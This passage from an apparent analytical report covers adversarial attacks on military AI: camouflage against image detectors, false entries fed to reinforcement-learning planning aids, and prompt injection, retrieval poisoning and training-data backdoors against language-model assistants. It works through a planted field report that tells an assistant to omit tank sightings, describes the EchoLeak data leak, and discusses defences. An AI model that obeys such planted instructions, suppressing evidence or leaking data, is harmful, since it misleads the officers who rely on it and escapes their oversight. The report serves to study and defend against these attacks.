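The main support for the image-matching theory comes from remarks by Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, at a think-tank discussion in September 2024. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* presents her remarks as official confirmation, but she made the narrower claim that if you put tyres on the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". She called this a "classic unclassified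 example" and used it to argue that soldiers should be able to label new images and retrain models themselves.

In her quoted remarks, she names no model and gives no error rate. She is also discussing software that recognises aircraft in pictures, while the original theory was about missile seekers that match the scene to a stored library, and tyres might confuse one but not the other.

Nobody has published evidence that the tyres saved an aircraft. SlashGear writes that they did not help during Operation Spider's Web, Ukraine's 2025 drone attack on Russian air bases, but attributes this to how Ukraine carried out the attack, so the case reveals little about whether tyres protect aircraft from missiles. Researchers could test Moore's claim cheaply by running common detectors on commercial satellite images of the same bombers with and without tyres. The missile theory is harder to check because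 doing so would require infrared images and the seeker's software.

A model trained on bare aircraft quite plausibly does worse on covered ones. Old tyres cost almost nothing, so Russia might keep using them even if they seldom worked.

### DARPA's GARD and SABER programmes

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has run two programmes on attacks of this kind. It created Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) because existing defences protected only against specific attacks their designers had anticipated (DARPA, 2019). GARD was meant to explain why models are vulnerable and to produce defences against broad categories of attack.

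DARPA's *GARD* lists the programme's products: Armory, a testbed for repeatable trials of defences; ART, a software library of attacks and defences; APRICOT, a set of images for research on physical patches; and a Google collection of sample defences for researchers to practise on. ART began outside the programme, which then developed it further, according to DARPA (2021). The RAND team used ART to make its desert patterns. In March 2024, DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reported that DARPA had handed defensive tools from the programme to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office.

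These products make it easier to test whether a defence works. None of them is a defence that works against broad categories of attack, which was the harder part of the original aim.

DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* states that attacks on AI "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings", so the risk to battlefield systems is largely unknown. Nobody has published a measurement of the tyres' effect either. The SABER programme is meant to build a red team that attacks AI in ground and air vehicles which could enter service within one to three years. Its manager, Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian, presented it to possible contractors on 12 March 2025 (Bastian, 2025).

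The programme excludes language models, but DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) confirms that tampering with the environment a model runs in counts as a valid attack. DARPA has so far published the programme's aims but no results, and may keep the most useful results secret.

### Defences against an attacker who adapts

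A defence that stops earlier patterns may fail against a new one designed to defeat it, so in a fair test, the attacker should know how the defence works.

In adversarial training, developers add attacked images with correct labels to the training data, so that the model learns to recognise objects despite the patterns. Typically for this approach, a detector trained with *PBCAT* (2025) was almost unaffected by patterns made for an unprotected detector, but held up less well against patterns made for it directly. Adversarial training can also make a model less accurate on clean images, and *ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) cites losses of up to 20 per cent.

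Wang and colleagues propose a less resource-intensive method for aerial detectors. During training, they black out everything outside the labelled vehicles and put patches of random pixels on the vehicles. They later mix the full images back in so that the detector does not learn that anything not black is a car. The method needs fewer than 1,000 labelled images.

Researchers tested the defence against attackers who did not know about it and against attackers who had the protected model's parameters. The detector's confidence stayed above 0.90 on clean images. Under attack, it was up to 0.32 higher than with the best rival defences, and gains were similar in tests with printed patches.

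That is encouraging, but "up to" describes the best case, and the main tests used a fixed camera above a street. Training on random patches also makes sense given Woo and Lee's figures, because a random pattern alone caused most of their detector's loss of precision.

Other defences check the image before the detector sees it, usually by looking for a suspicious patch and masking it. Wang and colleagues point out that attackers can design new patches that evade the patch-finder, and that attackers who knew image compression was being used as a defence have already beaten it. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences against 13 attacks on 11 detectors, using 94,000 images. It found that how well a defence locates patches is a poor guide to whether the detector then finds the object, so buyers should ask for the detector's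 accuracy with the defence running. Patch-finding defences would also struggle with Fang and colleagues' camouflage, because a fully repainted vehicle has no separate patch to find.

A second sensor makes the attacker's job harder, but a thermal camera is less independent of a visible one than it seems. The heat that a surface radiates per square metre is

M = εσT⁴

where T is its temperature, σ a physical constant and ε its emissivity, a property of the material between 0 and 1. Two materials at the same temperature can therefore look different to a thermal camera. *MEC-Patch* (2026) uses this to design a single patch against both cameras, tested in simulation. *CDUPatch* (2025) exploits the link between a surface's colour and its heat for the same purpose. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) describes real clothing that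 evaded detectors with four different ways of combining the two cameras, although at ground level. Radar would probably be harder to fool with a printed sheet, since it does not respond to colour.

People who look at the image themselves are hard to fool with printed patterns. But the philosopher David Danks warned in IEEE Spectrum in 2020 that software on the sensor may pass on only what it flags as unusual and discard the original image, leaving an analyst with nothing to check. The RAND scenario described earlier had a similar flaw, because reviewers saw only positive detections.

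A partial remedy is to keep the footage and have analysts watch a small random sample of what the detector marked as empty. Suppose the enemy hides trucks from the detector in 200 separate clips, and analysts watch 1 per cent of the clips marked as empty. Their chance of seeing at least one truck is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. They would still miss nearly all the others, but they would know that the enemy was deceiving the detector.

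How much that helps depends on how quickly developers can retrain the model. Moore complained that if retraining takes six months, the enemy can swap the tyres for something else the next day. The enemy may also learn about the new model quickly. Good access controls can keep an intruder away from the copy on a server, but a drone that carries its own detector may crash behind enemy lines with the model on board. Developers should therefore assume the enemy will eventually have the model, and choose defences by how well they work against an attacker who has it.

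## Misleading an AI that recommends moves in a simulated conflict

A planning aid recommends moves throughout a fight, whereas an image detector identifies what is in a picture. If one false entry leads the aid to recommend a bad move, the effects can last long after the data are correct again. Researchers have studied this problem mainly in games, using software trained to play by reinforcement learning.

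### Learning by trial

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial which action to take in each situation it observes. It plays a simulation thousands of times, gains points for good outcomes and loses them for bad ones, and gradually favours the actions that led to more points. The agent tries to maximise the total

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and γ a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 15 steps ahead still counts for 86 per cent of its value, so the agent will accept a small loss now for a larger gain later.

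Military aids of this kind are still experimental. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a US Army prototype for NGC2 that simulates a squad's attack on a mock village and looks for a better plan. The first version trained for 3.8 hours on a desktop computer, within the six-hour limit, but its squad never destroyed the enemy. Corbett concludes that pure reinforcement learning is probably not enough and proposes starting from the squad leader's own plan. He did not test attacks on the prototype itself. But the agent observes only its own position and that of its objective, so anyone who could move an enemy unit on the network's map would control half of its input.

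### The game and its players

Bissey, Gatesman and colleagues (2025) built a game called CyberStrike to find which false entries harm such an agent's performance most, and when. They work at MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, and published the study as *A Framework for Adversarial Analysis of Decision Support Systems Prior to Deployment*.

The agent plays the blue side and tries to break into a red network of eight nodes, one of which is the target. It has three hackers and an eavesdropper. Some red nodes defend others, and a hacker who attacks a node while its defender is still working is lost for the rest of the game. The eavesdropper can safely discover which nodes defend which. Blue knows none of these links at the start, so a good player maps the defences and then works inwards to the target. In the team's set-up, all seven other nodes must fall before the target is exposed.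 An air strike on a well-defended site is similar, because the aircraft must first deal with the batteries that cover the site.

At each step the agent receives 100 numbers. Of these, 36 describe the pieces on both sides, and the other 64 record what blue knows about which red node defends which. The agent then gives each of its four pieces one of nine orders (go to one of the eight nodes, or wait), which makes 9⁴ = 6,561 possible combinations.

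The team trained five agents using two standard methods. Two agents used DQN, which estimates how many points each action will eventually bring and picks the action with the highest estimate. The other three used A2C, which learns what probability to give each action. Each agent trained until it won 90 per cent of its games at its final level of difficulty.

### How the team ranked the false entries

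The attacker in this study is the red side, which wants to protect its network. It can change what the agent observes but not the game itself. It may alter only one number, at one step, and the new value must be possible in the game. The researchers chose the value with a one-step gradient formula also used against image models, so the attacker needs to know the agent's parameters.

The ranking procedure has four steps:

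1. Record 10,000 situations from an agent's games, with 5 per cent of its actions chosen at random for variety.
2. Alter each of the 100 numbers in each situation, which gives up to a million single changes.
3. Discard every change that leaves the agent's orders the same.
4. For the rest, play the game to its end without further interference and count the surviving red nodes.

The damage from a change is then

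damage = E[red nodes left, with the change] − E[red nodes left, without it]

where E is the average over repeated games. Averaging the damage over all steps ranks the 100 numbers, and plotting it step by step shows the best moment to attack.

For one DQN agent, eight of the ten most damaging numbers were entries about which node defends which. Chance could explain this, because 64 of the 100 numbers are of this kind, and ten numbers picked at random would include eight or more of them nearly one time in four. The top-ranked entry is more informative because it records whether node R3 defends node R2, a real link that the agent must account for to avoid losing a hacker.

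The timing of the attack could reverse its effect. Changing the R3 entry in either of the first two steps left fewer red nodes standing on average, which helped the AI the attack was meant to mislead. Changes at later steps helped red, most of all at steps 10 and 15. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025) credits earlier research by Lin and colleagues with showing that the timing of an attack matters as much as its size.

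The game's rules may explain why early attacks backfired. At the start, the agent does not know that R3 defends R2, so changing the entry from "unknown" to "known" gives it correct information. Once the agent has discovered the link, changing the entry to "unknown" hides it. After R3 has fallen, the entry no longer matters.

### One false entry and its consequences

Suppose blue has discovered the link and has already disabled R4, the node that defends R3. The right move is to hack R3 next and then R2. But red has gained access to the agent's input channel and resets the R3 entry to "unknown". The agent sends a hacker to R2, and blue loses the hacker when R3 counterattacks.

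At the next step the agent receives the correct entry again and identifies R3 as the correct target. But it now has two hackers instead of three, so the rest of the attack will probably take longer, and one more mistake would leave it with only one.

A detector that misses a truck in one frame may find it in the next, and the miss does not make the truck any better protected. In contrast, the hacker lost through a planning mistake does not come back. The planning mistake is also harder to review. An analyst can compare a label with the picture, but judging a move requires working out what would have happened otherwise, and the harm may appear only many steps later.

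A simple check would have caught this attack. The defences in CyberStrike do not change during a game, so a link that blue has discovered cannot become unknown again. The agent's network has no memory of the previous step, but ordinary software could compare each observation with the last and flag the missing link. An officer watching the map might also notice it. On a real battlefield, units move and old reports expire, so the same check would raise false alarms.

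The team also found that attacks tended to do more damage in situations the agent had rarely encountered, and suggests that the agent had trained too little on them. An enemy might therefore do something unusual before sending the false data.

### Whether an attack works on other agents

Bissey and colleagues also tested whether an attacker without a copy of the real agent could develop attacks on a substitute. They designed attacks on each of five agents and tried them on the other four. Each attack was meant to make the agent issue a specific set of orders, either to do nothing or to make a move typical of lost games.

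| Attack designed on | Agent attacked | How often it gave the intended orders |
|---|---|---|
| The same agent | DQN, trained with growing randomness | 45.8% |
| The same agent | DQN, trained without randomness | 2.3% |
| Any other agent | Either DQN agent | Never |
| The same agent or another | A2C agents | Rarely, at about the same rate in both cases |

An intruder who wants a DQN agent to give one particular order therefore seems to need that same agent to design the attack. Getting it to give any different order is easier. How often this worked depended mainly on which agent was attacked and, for the A2C agents, hardly at all on which agent was used to design the attack. Some of the agents may react to almost any change in their input, in which case a random false entry might work nearly as well, but the study doesn't report testing random entries.

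Two DQN agents are too little evidence to treat the method as a defence. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes attacks designed on A2C agents that still seriously harmed agents trained by other methods, although the attacker had to strike more often.

### Deciding which data to protect first

Developers could run the same procedure on a military aid before it enters service. The students who rated missile-defence aids had to guess how much harm corrupt data would do, whereas a simulation can measure it. How likely an enemy is to alter each feed would still be a matter of judgement. The example below uses invented numbers:

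| Data feed | Extra red nodes left after a false entry | Chance that the enemy can alter it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map of enemy defences | 0.8 | 5% | 0.040 |
| Reports of enemy losses | 0.3 | 20% | 0.060 |
| State of own forces | 0.5 | 1% | 0.005 |

A false map does the most damage, but reports of enemy losses need protection first because an enemy can fake a burnt-out vehicle without entering any network. Digital signatures suit the map entries but would not expose a fake wreck, since an honest scout would sign that report. The aid therefore needs a second source for reported losses, such as a radar that can detect whether the vehicle is still transmitting.

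A more realistic game provides some evidence that feeds differ this much. In *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control*, Dabholkar, Hare and colleagues (2024) worked with the US Army Research Laboratory on a version of the strategy game StarCraft II in which an agent commands an armoured force. The agent received a map image and a list of 287 numbers about the units. Small changes to the list did little damage, but small changes to the image alone did about as much as changes to both, so in that case developers should secure the map first.

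Ranking entries by average damage can also mislead. In CyberStrike, the attack backfired in the early steps, which offset part of the later harm. An entry that is harmless at 19 steps and disastrous at the twentieth might rank near the bottom, so developers should also rank entries by their worst step. Knowing that step could let the aid ask for confirmation only before the moves that matter most and stay fast the rest of the time.

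The ranking applies to one agent, so developers would have to repeat it after each retraining. If a fifth of the million changes altered the agent's orders, and an average of ten steps remained after each, the simulator would have to play two million steps for a single pass. That is easy for a game with eight nodes but could be slow for a detailed battle simulation. Bissey and colleagues used sampling to reduce the work. An enemy who obtained the ranking would also learn what to falsify and when, so it needs as much protection as the model.

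### From the game to a real network

CyberStrike is a small game with fixed rules written by its designers, and an agent's orders take effect without anyone's approval. McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) warn in *SoK*, a review of reinforcement learning in cybersecurity, that moving agents from laboratory simulations to real networks can introduce many problems. A ranking's accuracy depends on the simulator used to produce it. If the simulator leaves out jamming, for example, the ranking cannot show which feed matters most when the radios fail.

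The StarCraft study is closer to a land battle. In a scenario where the agent's force had to cross a dry riverbed, false data led the agent to send troops to places with no enemy. The aircraft it needed to win ended with 2 per cent of their health on average. Half-trained agents were less affected by the attack, but mostly because they gave the same orders whatever they observed. A buyer should therefore not accept a good robustness score without also checking how good the aid's recommendations are.

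Red follows a script in StarCraft and fixed rules in CyberStrike, so neither study shows how an agent would cope with an enemy who adapts. *Trident* (2026) suggests that it might cope badly. A small language model learned to attack networks guarded by trained agents. In one simulation, where defenders score only penalties, it worsened their score by an average of 628 per cent. In another, it cut their reward by over 99 per cent. A ranking that developers made against a scripted enemy may not hold against one that learns.

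Bissey et al. and Dabholkar et al. both assume that the attacker knows the agent's parameters and can alter its data. More recent work shows that the attacker often doesn't need the parameters. In *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025) attacked teams of cooperating agents in 22 tasks without access to the model, its actions or the training simulation. Their method makes teammates' observations conflict, so that two agents chasing one target head for different places. They could prepare the attack from recordings of as few as 1,000 steps of the agents' observations. In the worst case, the attack made a task take almost four times as long as usual. A second version, which cannot read the data it alters, was less reliable, and in three of six StarCraft games it was hardly better than random noise.

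But Andam and colleagues assume that the attacker can alter the observations, and do not examine how he would gain that ability. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) describes an attack that likewise needs only recordings to prepare, but must then read and change the live data at every step. As in RAND's test on an image classifier, keeping the model secret offers little protection against someone who can write to its feeds.

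The CyberStrike results may also understate the danger, because the team tested only single changes. An intruder with lasting access could make several changes that support each other, including one in the second source. The gain from coordination may be modest, though. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that linked each change to the ones before it and did about 3 per cent better than earlier attacks that also planned ahead.

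Developers can also train an agent to withstand false observations. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) does this for changes up to a known size, and excludes larger changes that alter the meaning of what the agent observes. This approach suits noise in a sensor reading better than it suits the R3 entry. That entry is either "known" or "unknown", so even the smallest possible change reverses its meaning.

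## Language-model assistants on defence networks

The agent in CyberStrike received 100 numbers whose meanings its designers had fixed. A language model receives text, so anyone who writes a report, an email or a web page that reaches the model supplies part of its input. More than half of the US Department of Defense's three million personnel have now used a language model at work.

### GenAI.mil and its assistants

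The US Department of Defense, which also calls itself the Department of War, opened its GenAI.mil platform on 9 December 2025 with one assistant, a version of Google's Gemini. It added versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and of Grok on 31 August 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). The department had also planned to add Anthropic's Claude, but it fell out with Anthropic over the company's limits on using Claude for surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons.

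| Assistant | Supplier | Main tools |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini for Government | Google | Document retrieval, web search, a builder for custom agents |
| ChatGPT Mil | OpenAI | Chat, files, projects, custom versions of ChatGPT |
| Grok for Government | Starshield AI | Several reasoning modes, customisable workspaces, lasting projects, reusable "playbooks" |

All three are approved at Impact Level 5, the department's highest level for cloud systems with unclassified data, and may handle controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) describes how the Defense Information Systems Agency builds a separate environment for each model while the National Security Agency looks for ways that attackers might get in or the model might get out. Fortune (2026) reports that ChatGPT Mil keeps its data inside that environment.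 These measures make it harder to break in but protect much less against hostile text in a document that an authorised user uploads.

Agents carry more risk than chatbots because they act on instructions as well as answering questions. Staff describe a task in ordinary language, and Google's Agent Designer builds an agent to do it. Staff made 103,000 agents in under five weeks, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026). Popular ones draft after-action reports and staff estimates of what an operation requires. Agents can take in various data sources, and users can share them with their teams, according to the department's *Launch of Agent Designer*. A badly designed agent, or one that an insider has built to mislead, could therefore reach many people who never saw its instructions.

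Officials told Nextgov that they do not want to use the models on GenAI.mil for combat, but the department is also putting language models closer to operations. On 1 May 2026 it announced agreements with eight companies to supply classified networks, according to SOAA's *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier*. In September James Mazol, a senior research official, said the most advanced models would spread to the secret and top-secret networks and to special access programmes (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) describes a separate project, Thunderforge, which is meant to draft operations plans and orders.

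The platform has continued to change since August. Mazol counted 1.7 million users in total, about half a million of whom use it nearly every day. Within two days, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a higher figure from another official. The officials were probably counting different things, since a single week cannot have more users than the platform has ever had. That month the department also expected to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). By late November it had renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office (SIO). *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reported that outside experts asked the renamed office to publish as much as its predecessor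 had.

### How an assistant finds documents and answers

A language model learns from a fixed body of text, so by itself it knows nothing about yesterday's reports. Developers get round this with retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant documents and hands them to the model along with the question. Gemini on GenAI.mil uses it, according to the Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025). A typical system works like this:

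1. Software cuts every document into passages of a few hundred words. A second, smaller model turns each passage into a vector, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions.
2. A user asks a question, and the software turns that into a vector too.
3. The software compares the question's vector q with each passage's vector d and picks the passages with the highest similarity, perhaps the top eight:

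   similarity = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

4. It joins the developer's standing instructions, the user's question and the eight passages into one long text.
5. The model reads that text and writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word.
6. If the assistant has tools, the model can also write a request, for example to open a file. Other software carries out the request, adds the result to the text and lets the model continue.

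The weakness lies in the fourth and fifth steps. At each point the model computes

P(xₜ | x₁, x₂, …, xₜ₋₁)

which is the probability of the next token xₜ given all the tokens before it. The officer's question and the enemy's sentence are both among those tokens. Developers put markers between the parts and train the model to give more weight to its standing instructions than to retrieved text. But the markers are tokens too, and the model's respect for them is a learned tendency. No mechanism enforces it.

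Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older database flaw in which text typed into a web form could run as a command. Programmers largely solved that problem by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never executes the data. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that language models have no equivalent separation and that developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection.

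Training a model to ignore every instruction in a document would not work, because an operations order consists largely of instructions and an officer may reasonably ask an assistant to follow the steps in a checklist. The model has to identify which instructions its user would want it to follow, and an attacker can write text that makes it misidentify them.

### A planted report

Suppose a staff officer on a classified network asks an assistant to summarise the past day's enemy activity near a river crossing. The assistant retrieves eight reports. Three describe tanks arriving in a wood north of the crossing. Another, sent from the account of a scout whose tablet the enemy has captured, describes an empty road and ends with a note to the assistant claiming that the tank sightings are duplicates and should be left out.

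If the model complies, the officer reads a fluent summary that describes the sector as quiet and cites genuine reports. The three sightings are still in the data store and on the map. Anyone who opened all eight reports would find them, but the officer asked for a summary so as not to read them all.

A false report with no hidden instruction could also do harm by stating that the tanks had left, but a human analyst would weigh it against the other three reports and probably notice the conflict. The injected instruction is worse because it can suppress those three reports.

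Further damage depends on what the assistant is allowed to do. Many assistants act with their user's full permissions, which is convenient because they can find anything the user can.

| What the assistant may do | What the planted text could cause |
|---|---|
| Read the eight reports and write a summary | A false or incomplete summary |
| Search every file the officer may open | Secrets from unrelated files in a summary that other people will read |
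| Send messages or load web addresses | Disclosure to someone outside the headquarters |
| Edit or delete files | False entries that other staff and other decision aids then rely on |

On the early NGC2 prototype, a language-model assistant could have searched all the data. Logs might not help much in distinguishing its actions from those of the officer using it, because they would record both under the officer's name unless developers had given the assistant its own identity.

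Disclosure of this kind has a civilian precedent in EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security company Aim Security described in June 2025. Copilot is an office assistant that can search its user's mail and files. An attacker only had to send an email containing instructions. When the recipient later asked Copilot about something related, the assistant retrieved the email, followed the instructions and could leak internal data through a web address, without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it knew of no customers who had been harmed.

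The department presents Gemini's use of Google Search as a way to make its answers more reliable, and it probably does reduce ordinary mistakes. But it also allows text on a public website to reach the assistant, so an attacker could try to influence an answer without a captured tablet or an account on any military network.

### Poisoning the documents an assistant retrieves

In retrieval poisoning, an attacker plants false or hostile passages in the documents an assistant searches for answers. The passages may contain hidden instructions, but plain falsehoods can be enough. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) added to a collection of millions of texts five malicious ones for each question they targeted, and the system gave the attacker's answer about 90 per cent of the time.

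Five planted texts can outweigh millions of genuine ones because the model receives only the few passages whose vectors best match the question. An attacker who can guess the question can write passages that match it closely and so make up most of what the model receives. Adding more genuine documents therefore gives little protection unless they match the question equally well.

How easily an attacker can plant a false document depends on who can write to the store that the assistant searches. In June 2026 the US defence department moved GAMECHANGER, a search tool for more than 50,000 defence policy documents, to GenAI.mil (CDAO, 2026). An outsider would find it hard to add a false document to an official collection, and a reader can check a surprising answer against the published policy. A store of field reports is much more exposed because hundreds of soldiers add to it every day and there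 is no reference copy to check against.

In *How Frontier AI Reshapes System-Level Security Risk Dynamics in Critical Infrastructure*, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues at the Australian research agency CSIRO describe a hypothetical attack on an electricity grid. An attacker corrupts a source from which an operator's assistant retrieves manuals and notices. The assistant recommends an unsafe switching action that seems consistent with procedure, and a tired operator accepts it. Other tools then reuse the wrong information, which delays the recovery. The case would apply equally well to a military headquarters, but the team did not test it on a real assistant.

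Staff can repair a poisoned store if logs record who added each passage. Once they find the false passages, they can delete them, and the next answer will be sound.

### Poisoning the model's training data

Removing a fault from the model itself is harder. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute measured how many documents it takes to plant one (Souly, Rando and colleagues, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025). They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random words, and was intended to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

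The attack was unreliable with 100 documents, but 250 were enough at every model size. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this gave it no extra protection. The 250 documents made up about 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training data.

If the number of poisoned documents matters rather than their share of the training data, anyone who can publish a few hundred web pages that a developer later collects could poison a large model. Many people had assumed that an attacker must control a certain share of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison. In the TNO experiment with truck and tank images, 20 per cent was not enough. A filter that removed nine in ten of the poisoned pages would only raise the number the attacker must publish from 250 to 2,500.

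The experiment only taught models to write gibberish, however, which is a simple and obvious fault. A model that left tanks out of otherwise normal summaries would be far more useful to an enemy, and the experiment does not show that 250 documents could teach a model to do that. The models were also much smaller than today's leading ones and had not had the later training that turns a model into an assistant, which might weaken a planted fault. Even gibberish could matter if the enemy put the trigger phrase into intercepted radio traffic just before an attack and the assistant stopped producing usable summaries.

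The department can do little about this directly, because Google, OpenAI and Grok's developers choose their own training data. It can test the finished models, but a tester who does not know the trigger is unlikely to type it. Using several suppliers helps somewhat, because a fault in one model may not be in the others.

### The red-team pilot on military medicine

One of the department's few published tests of language models with a large group of its own staff was in medicine. Its AI office ran the Crowdsourced AI Red-Teaming pilot with Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that arranges public tests of AI systems, and announced the results in January 2025. More than 200 clinicians and health analysts from the Defense Health Agency, the military's medical university and the armed services tested three popular language models on summarising clinical notes and answering medical questions as a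 chatbot.

Participants reported more than 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases, about four each. The office planned to turn the findings into benchmark data for testing later products. Doctors are well suited to this work because a security specialist might not notice that a summary has left out a drug allergy.

The total is hard to interpret and is not a failure rate, because the announcement gave neither the names of the models nor the number of attempts, and the "potential" findings may include duplicates and harmless oddities. The participants were also mostly looking for what might go wrong in ordinary use. A clinician trying a difficult question does not test an assistant the way an intelligence service would by planting a document it had spent months testing. The pilot is better evidence that assistants make mistakes their users need expertise to spot, and errors caused by an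 attacker could go unnoticed among them.

### How often injections succeed

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* (2025) includes results from a benchmark of strong prompt-injection attacks, which the security company Gray Swan developed and ran. It covers earlier commercial models from two of GenAI.mil's suppliers. The figures below show how often at least one attempt succeeded:

| Model, late 2025 | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
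|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5% | 34% | 63% |
| GPT-5.1 | 13% | 58% | 88% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13% | 61% | 92% |

A single attempt usually fails, but an attacker who keeps trying is more likely to succeed. If each attempt on Gemini had an independent 13 per cent chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 75 per cent of the time. The measured figure was lower, which suggests that many different attacks fail in some situations, while only a few attempts are needed in others.

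Results for 2026 models vary more with the task than with the model. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card*, from February 2026, reports that in a coding test the attacks never succeeded, even with 200 attempts. When the same model operated a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, the attacks succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time with one attempt and 78.6 per cent with 200. Extra safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure to 57.1 per cent.

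These percentages come from commercial models that their makers have since replaced, and the military versions have added security functions, so the rates for GenAI.mil may differ. The department has published no rates of its own. An enemy planting reports would also get less feedback than the attackers in these tests, because he would seldom see the assistant's summary. But he can practise on the public versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok as often as he likes, then plant only the reports that worked. An attack that works on a public version may still fail on the military one, and he has few ways to test it under closer conditions without entering the network.

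### Filters and ARGUS

A filter checks text entering or leaving the model and blocks whatever looks like an attack. It is easy to add and catches known tricks. Military documents are harder to filter because they are full of legitimate commands, and a strict filter would block real orders.

The Army has built the Army Responsible-AI Guardrail Utility System (ARGUS), which runs more than 1,000 automated tests on a language model before deployment to check for prompt injection, bias and harmful content. It also has an "enforce mode" that can block malicious prompts or outputs, according to Hochenberg (2026), in *CECOM ASIC hosts Summer 2026 System Security Engineering Forum*. Automation is most useful for repeating tests. Suppliers update their models often, and the Army can rerun the same tests after each update to see at once whether an old weakness has returned.

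The article on ARGUS says enforce mode ensures that soldiers' AI systems are secure and reliable, but no filter can guarantee that. The Army has not published how many attacks ARGUS catches, how often it blocks harmless text or which assistants it protects. A model that passes 1,000 known tests may still fail a new one that an attacker has written with those tests in mind.

Published defences have done badly against such attackers. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities tested 12 recent defences against prompt injection and attempts to make models break their rules. Most of the papers introducing these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues designed new attacks for each defence, which succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences. As with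 many defences for image detectors, the designers had mainly tested against existing attacks.

### Separating trusted from untrusted text

Another approach is to mark which text comes from outside. Hines and colleagues (2024) at Microsoft proposed "spotlighting", which alters retrieved text, for example by putting a special character between the words, and tells the model never to obey text in that form. In their tests, this reduced the attack success rate from more than 50 per cent to under 2 per cent. Spotlighting was one of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues later broke. Marking helps the model distinguish outside text but doesn't prevent it from following instructions in that text.

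*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, which defends an assistant against planted instructions by dividing its work between two models and ordinary software. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The second reads the untrusted documents but has no tools. The software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks every action against fixed rules. A planted report cannot add a step such as "send this file", because the model that writes the steps never reads the report. CaMeL completed 77 per cent of a standard set of office tasks, compared with 84 per cent for the same kind of assistant without the defence.

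A loss of seven percentage points is reasonable in exchange for protecting files. But CaMeL would not protect the summary in the river-crossing example, because the second model still has to read and summarise the reports, and a planted instruction can still distort what it writes. This matters a great deal for a decision aid, since the enemy may only want to make the summary misleading.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025) describes processing each document separately, which would help there. In the example, a model would read one report at a time and fill in a form with the type of vehicle, the number, the place and the time. Ordinary software would then list the eight forms. The planted report could still contain false information about its own road, but it could no longer cause the tanks on the other three roads to be left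 out. The officer would get a table instead of a prose summary and would have to connect the reports without help.

### Limited permissions and human approval

Least privilege helps even when an injection succeeds. An assistant that summarises reports needs to read them, but it rarely needs to send email and almost never needs to delete anything. Thapa and colleagues recommend what they call bounded deployment: narrow permissions, tools supervised by other software, isolation, a way to undo changes, and human approval at important points.

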